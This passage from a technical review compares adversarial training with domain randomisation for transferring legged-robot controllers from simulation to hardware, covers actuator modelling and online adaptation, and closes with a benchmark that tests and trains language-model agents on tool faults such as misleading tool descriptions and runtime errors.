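Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison with domain randomisation in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*. They trained walking policies for the Unitree G1, which senses the ground ahead with a laser scanner. An adversary network could distort the policy's observations, terrain map and commands, the gains of the joint controllers, and the motor torques. Domain randomisation disturbed the same quantities within the same limits.

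The adversary also chose when to attack and received a penalty for each attack, which encouraged it to wait until the robot was vulnerable. In one simulated run, it left the robot alone on flat ground, then attacked briefly as the robot was about to climb a staircase, which made the robot fall.

The timing of attacks affects performance even without disturbances, because a policy attacked at every step learns to move defensively all the time. In undisturbed simulation, policies trained against constant attacks lost more performance than the randomised policy, while those trained against selective attacks lost less as the attacks grew stronger. Penalising attacks too heavily also hurt performance, because the adversary then attacked too rarely for the policy to learn from them. At the standard attack strength, the selective method had a speed error of 0.195 metres per second in undisturbed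 simulation, slightly below the 0.206 for domain randomisation.

On the real robot, the team ran each policy 20 times on each of five terrains, which included slopes of up to 30 degrees and steps 16 centimetres high.

| Terrain | Domain randomisation | Selective adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

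Over all terrains, failures fell from 36 in 100 trials to 10. With 20 trials per policy on each terrain, the differences on slopes and stairs are larger than chance would usually produce, but those on the other three terrains could each be due to chance. In a separate test, the robot had to copy a 48-second dance. It lost its balance after 26 seconds under the randomised policy and finished the dance under the adversarial policy.

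The randomised policy often tripped on thin ridges where two terrains met, because they barely showed up in the laser map. The policy trained against the adversary handled them better, perhaps because the adversary had distorted that map during training.

There are two reasons to be careful with these results. The adversarial phase started from a policy that had already been trained, so its final policy may have had more training than the randomised one. The comparison also seems to involve only one policy per method, and the simulated benchmarks showed that policies trained with the same method can differ widely.

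### Attacks on a controller that already worked in the field

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a controller that was already unusually robust. It had been trained with random disturbances and had walked a four-legged ANYmal robot through underground courses in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition. The team trained an adversary to make the robot fall using three kinds of small disturbance: misleading speed commands, errors of up to 3 degrees in the robot's estimate of its tilt, and pushes of up to 15 newtons on its feet. They limited how fast the disturbances could change, since real sensor errors do not jump back and forth at every step.

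On the real robot, the team used only the commands and the tilt errors, because they could not reproduce the simulated pushes exactly. The robot lost its balance on flat ground, as it had in simulation. When the team reduced the limit on the tilt error to 2 degrees, the robot stayed up both in simulation and in reality. The original limit was realistic, since motion capture showed that the robot's own tilt estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees during ordinary indoor walking.

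In simulation, none of the three kinds of disturbance could topple the robot alone, but any two together could. This supports testing combinations of parameters, because a controller can pass every one-at-a-time test and still fail when two modest problems coincide.

The team then trained the controller further, replacing its random disturbances with the learned adversary 5% of the time. They kept the share low because frequent attacks would make the policy too cautious. New adversaries could not topple the retrained controller in simulation or on the robot, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees. The robot also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original controller quickly lost it. Across four terrains, the average speed error fell slightly on one and rose by at most 0.008 metres per second on the others.

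This is good evidence that a little adversarial training can fix weaknesses in a strong controller with almost no loss of speed. It doesn't isolate the adversary's effect, because the retrained controller had also trained for longer. The indoor tests are demonstrations, with no success rates reported.

### Why these adversaries do not minimise the return

The adversaries for the humanoid and ANYmal are rewarded for making the robot fall, tilt or shake, rather than simply for lowering the policy's return, so neither is a pure max-min opponent.

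In simulation, Shi and colleagues gave the adversary the negative of the policy's reward, and it never made the robot fall. A walking reward contains many terms, such as speed accuracy, foot clearance and a torque penalty, and it was easier for the adversary to lower the reward by making the robot walk badly, with poor speed tracking and high torques. The reward after a fall was zero, which was better for the policy than being penalised at every step.

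Max-min training with such a reward may produce a policy that is robust against clumsy walking but still falls. One remedy is to penalize falls heavily enough in the reward. Giving the adversary its own goal is often easier, but training then no longer optimizes the worst-case return, so it gives no lower bound on the real return even if the real robot lies in Ω.

### Demonstrations without a baseline

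*Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* (Long, Yu and colleagues, 2024) adapted H-infinity control to legged robots. During training, a network pushes the robot's trunk with up to 100 newtons, and the policy is trained to keep its total loss of task reward below a constant η times the total force. In simulation, a policy trained against the same network without this constraint failed immediately on every terrain, while the constrained policy matched or beat one trained on random pushes. The constrained policy also survived many attacks from a new adversary trained specifically against it, while the other policies fell at the first attack.

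The team then ran the policies on real robots. A Unitree Aliengo climbed stairs and crossed slippery ground while people pulled and kicked it, and an A1 walked on its hind legs while heavy objects hit it. These runs show that the policies transfer, but the team reported no success rates and ran no other policy on the robots, so the runs cannot show that the adversary helped outside the simulator.

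People are also poor at finding a controller's weak points. Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple a simulated robot by joystick, using pushes of up to 100 newtons and misleading commands. Each volunteer had five minutes, and only three succeeded. A learned adversary with similar powers toppled the robot in 1.4 seconds on average. Four standard tests that used random pushes produced no falls in 1,000 trials, although a learned adversary made the same controller fall every time. A robot that survives kicks in a video may therefore still have a weakness that is easy to trigger.

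### The record of domain randomisation

Most well-known transfers from simulation to hardware used domain randomisation. He and Xu's survey, updated in November 2026, lists a quadrotor that flew on a policy trained entirely in randomised synthetic scenes, and Peng and colleagues' object-pushing policy, which worked on the physical arm without further training. OpenAI used randomised images and physics to train a 24-joint robot hand to turn an object in its fingers. It later trained a hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, with the randomisation ranges widening automatically during training.

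These successes show that maximising an average can be enough for very difficult tasks. Nobody tested a max-min objective on the same hand, so we don't know whether it would have done worse.

Randomisation can decide whether a policy transfers at all, even when it makes no difference to simulated scores at the nominal setting. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) compared policies trained with and without it. On the first simulated terrain level, the policy trained without randomisation survived 95% of its runs, compared with 91% and 94% for two policies trained with it, although the first policy was also tested without random disturbances. On the real bicycle, policies trained without randomisation caused such strong vibrations that the bicycle fell immediately.

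Randomisation does not always help. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) tested three walking policies on uneven ground. One had trained on increasingly steep slopes, one on varying friction, and one without any randomisation. The slope policy walked well, as expected, but so did the policy with no randomisation, while the friction policy fell in some trials. Luck in individual training runs could explain part of this, but the result still suggests that randomising one quantity does not make a policy robust in general.

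*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest hardware study of these choices so far. It covers more than 10,000 real trials of two-armed robots, controlled by models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Varying the table height and camera position in training helped more than varying textures or lighting. More realistic graphics and physics also helped, with diminishing returns. Reinforcement learning in the simulator made the policies more resilient than imitation alone, and combining it with randomisation helped further.

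Jin and colleagues also found that redrawing the random factors at every frame worked better than keeping them fixed for an episode. In the hedging example, however, redrawing the volatility every day did harm. The results probably differ because a trading policy needs to estimate the volatility, whereas the pattern on a wall is irrelevant to grasping a cup, so a policy loses nothing by learning to ignore it. Their study did not include worst-case training.

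### Better actuator models

Randomisation has failed when the simulator left out something important. According to He and Xu, Tan and colleagues found in 2018 that randomising the simulator's physics was not enough to transfer a policy to a four-legged robot. They first had to improve the simulator's model of the motors, and then randomised only what remained uncertain. The same limitation appeared with static friction on Saturn Lite, and it applies equally to max-min training.

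A year later, Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the equations for ANYmal's motors with a network trained on recordings of the real ones. The resulting policies worked on the robot without further training and could get it back on its feet after a fall. More recently, ASAP extended this approach to whole movements on the G1 humanoid. It learns from real runs how to correct the simulated actions, then continues training the policy in the corrected simulator. A racing drone that beat human champions also relied on corrections learned from real flights.

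Better modelling of this kind helps robust training because it moves the centre of Ω closer to the real system. The designer can then make Ω smaller and give up less performance.

### Adapting on the robot

Another approach is to estimate the conditions a robot is operating in and adapt its behavior to them. Kumar and colleagues introduced rapid motor adaptation in 2021. A policy first trains in simulation with access to a compact description of hidden conditions, such as friction and load. A second network then learns to estimate that description from the recent history of states and actions. On the real A1, where the true values are unavailable, the policy uses this network's estimates and adapts within a fraction of a second.

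Lee and colleagues had used a related scheme on ANYmal in 2020. They used a teacher policy with access to terrain information to train a student policy that received only the history of the robot's joint and motion measurements. The student controlled the robot across varied terrain without real-world training. By 2024, Radosavovic and colleagues had a Digit humanoid walking outdoors under the control of a transformer that took the robot's recent observations and actions as input. The transformer's weights stayed fixed while the robot walked, so all the adaptation came from changes in that input.

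These results suggest that memory also helps on hardware when a parameter is fixed. The adaptive policies still depend on randomised training, since a network can only learn to recognise conditions included in its simulations. They also take a moment to adapt, which may be too long if the robot slips on its first step.

### How far to trust the comparisons

The A1 and humanoid trials both compared an adversarial method with domain randomisation on real hardware, but their results conflict on the harder tasks. Domain randomisation was better for walking on the A1, whereas the adversarial method was better on every terrain with the humanoid. The trials differed in the robot, the base algorithm, the disturbances and the adversary's goal, so we can't tell from these results which difference matters. The A1's penalised policy was also trained only in an undisturbed simulator, while the humanoid's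 adversary disturbed the simulator directly.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. An experimenter needs about 200 trials per policy to reliably distinguish an 80% success rate from a 90% one. With 20 trials, an experimenter can detect a difference like the one on the stairs, but would usually miss a smaller one and would probably miss the rare failures that worst-case training is supposed to prevent. A policy that fails in 1% of attempts has an 82% chance of getting through 20 trials without failing.

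He and Xu graded the main claim in each of 185 papers on transfer in robot learning, a broader topic than robust training. In 145 of them, the experiment isolated the effect of whatever the paper transferred, but only 15 of those also reported how much the results varied. He and Xu found no independent replication that met their definition. They curated the selection of papers, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field, but the findings are still a reason for designers not to treat any single hardware result in this section as settled.

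### Language agents with unreliable tools

The gap between training and deployment also affects language models that call software tools, such as a search service or a database. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats clean training data as the simulator and everyday software faults as reality. It disturbs 199 tasks in 22 ways, each based on a documented failure. Some disturbances add typing errors or duplicate tool names. Others give tools misleading names, costs or response times, or make the first call fail with an error such as a timeout.

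Across 21 models, typing errors and rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Misleading tool information lowered it by about 40 points on average and runtime errors by about 30. Larger models were more accurate on clean tasks, but these faults did not reliably affect them less.

Zhou and colleagues then applied domain randomisation to a model with 3 billion parameters. They kept an existing reinforcement learning recipe but replaced its roughly 4,000 clean training examples with disturbed ones. They left out runtime errors to test whether robustness would carry over to these errors.

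| Test condition | Clean training | Randomised training |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Typing errors and rewording | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Duplicate or similar tools | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| Misleading tool information | 18.8% | 31.2% |
| Runtime errors | 32.3% | 41.2% |

Performance on clean tasks did not drop. The gain on runtime errors is more surprising, because the randomised model never trained on them. It came mostly from retrying more often. After an error, the randomised model made no second call in 240 cases, compared with 380 for the model trained on clean data. Wrong second calls rose slightly, from 428 to 462.

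Training still helped less against a disturbance it left out. When the training set covered only typing errors, rewording and confusing tools, accuracy under misleading information rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. Including misleading information in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3%.

This experiment tests randomisation, whose objective is an average over disturbances. A max-min version would concentrate on whichever disturbance lowers accuracy most, but the results don't show whether that would help. The test is also still a benchmark, in which software produces imitations of real faults on schedule and each task needs only one correct tool call. An agent working through a long job would have more chances both to recover from an error and to compound it.
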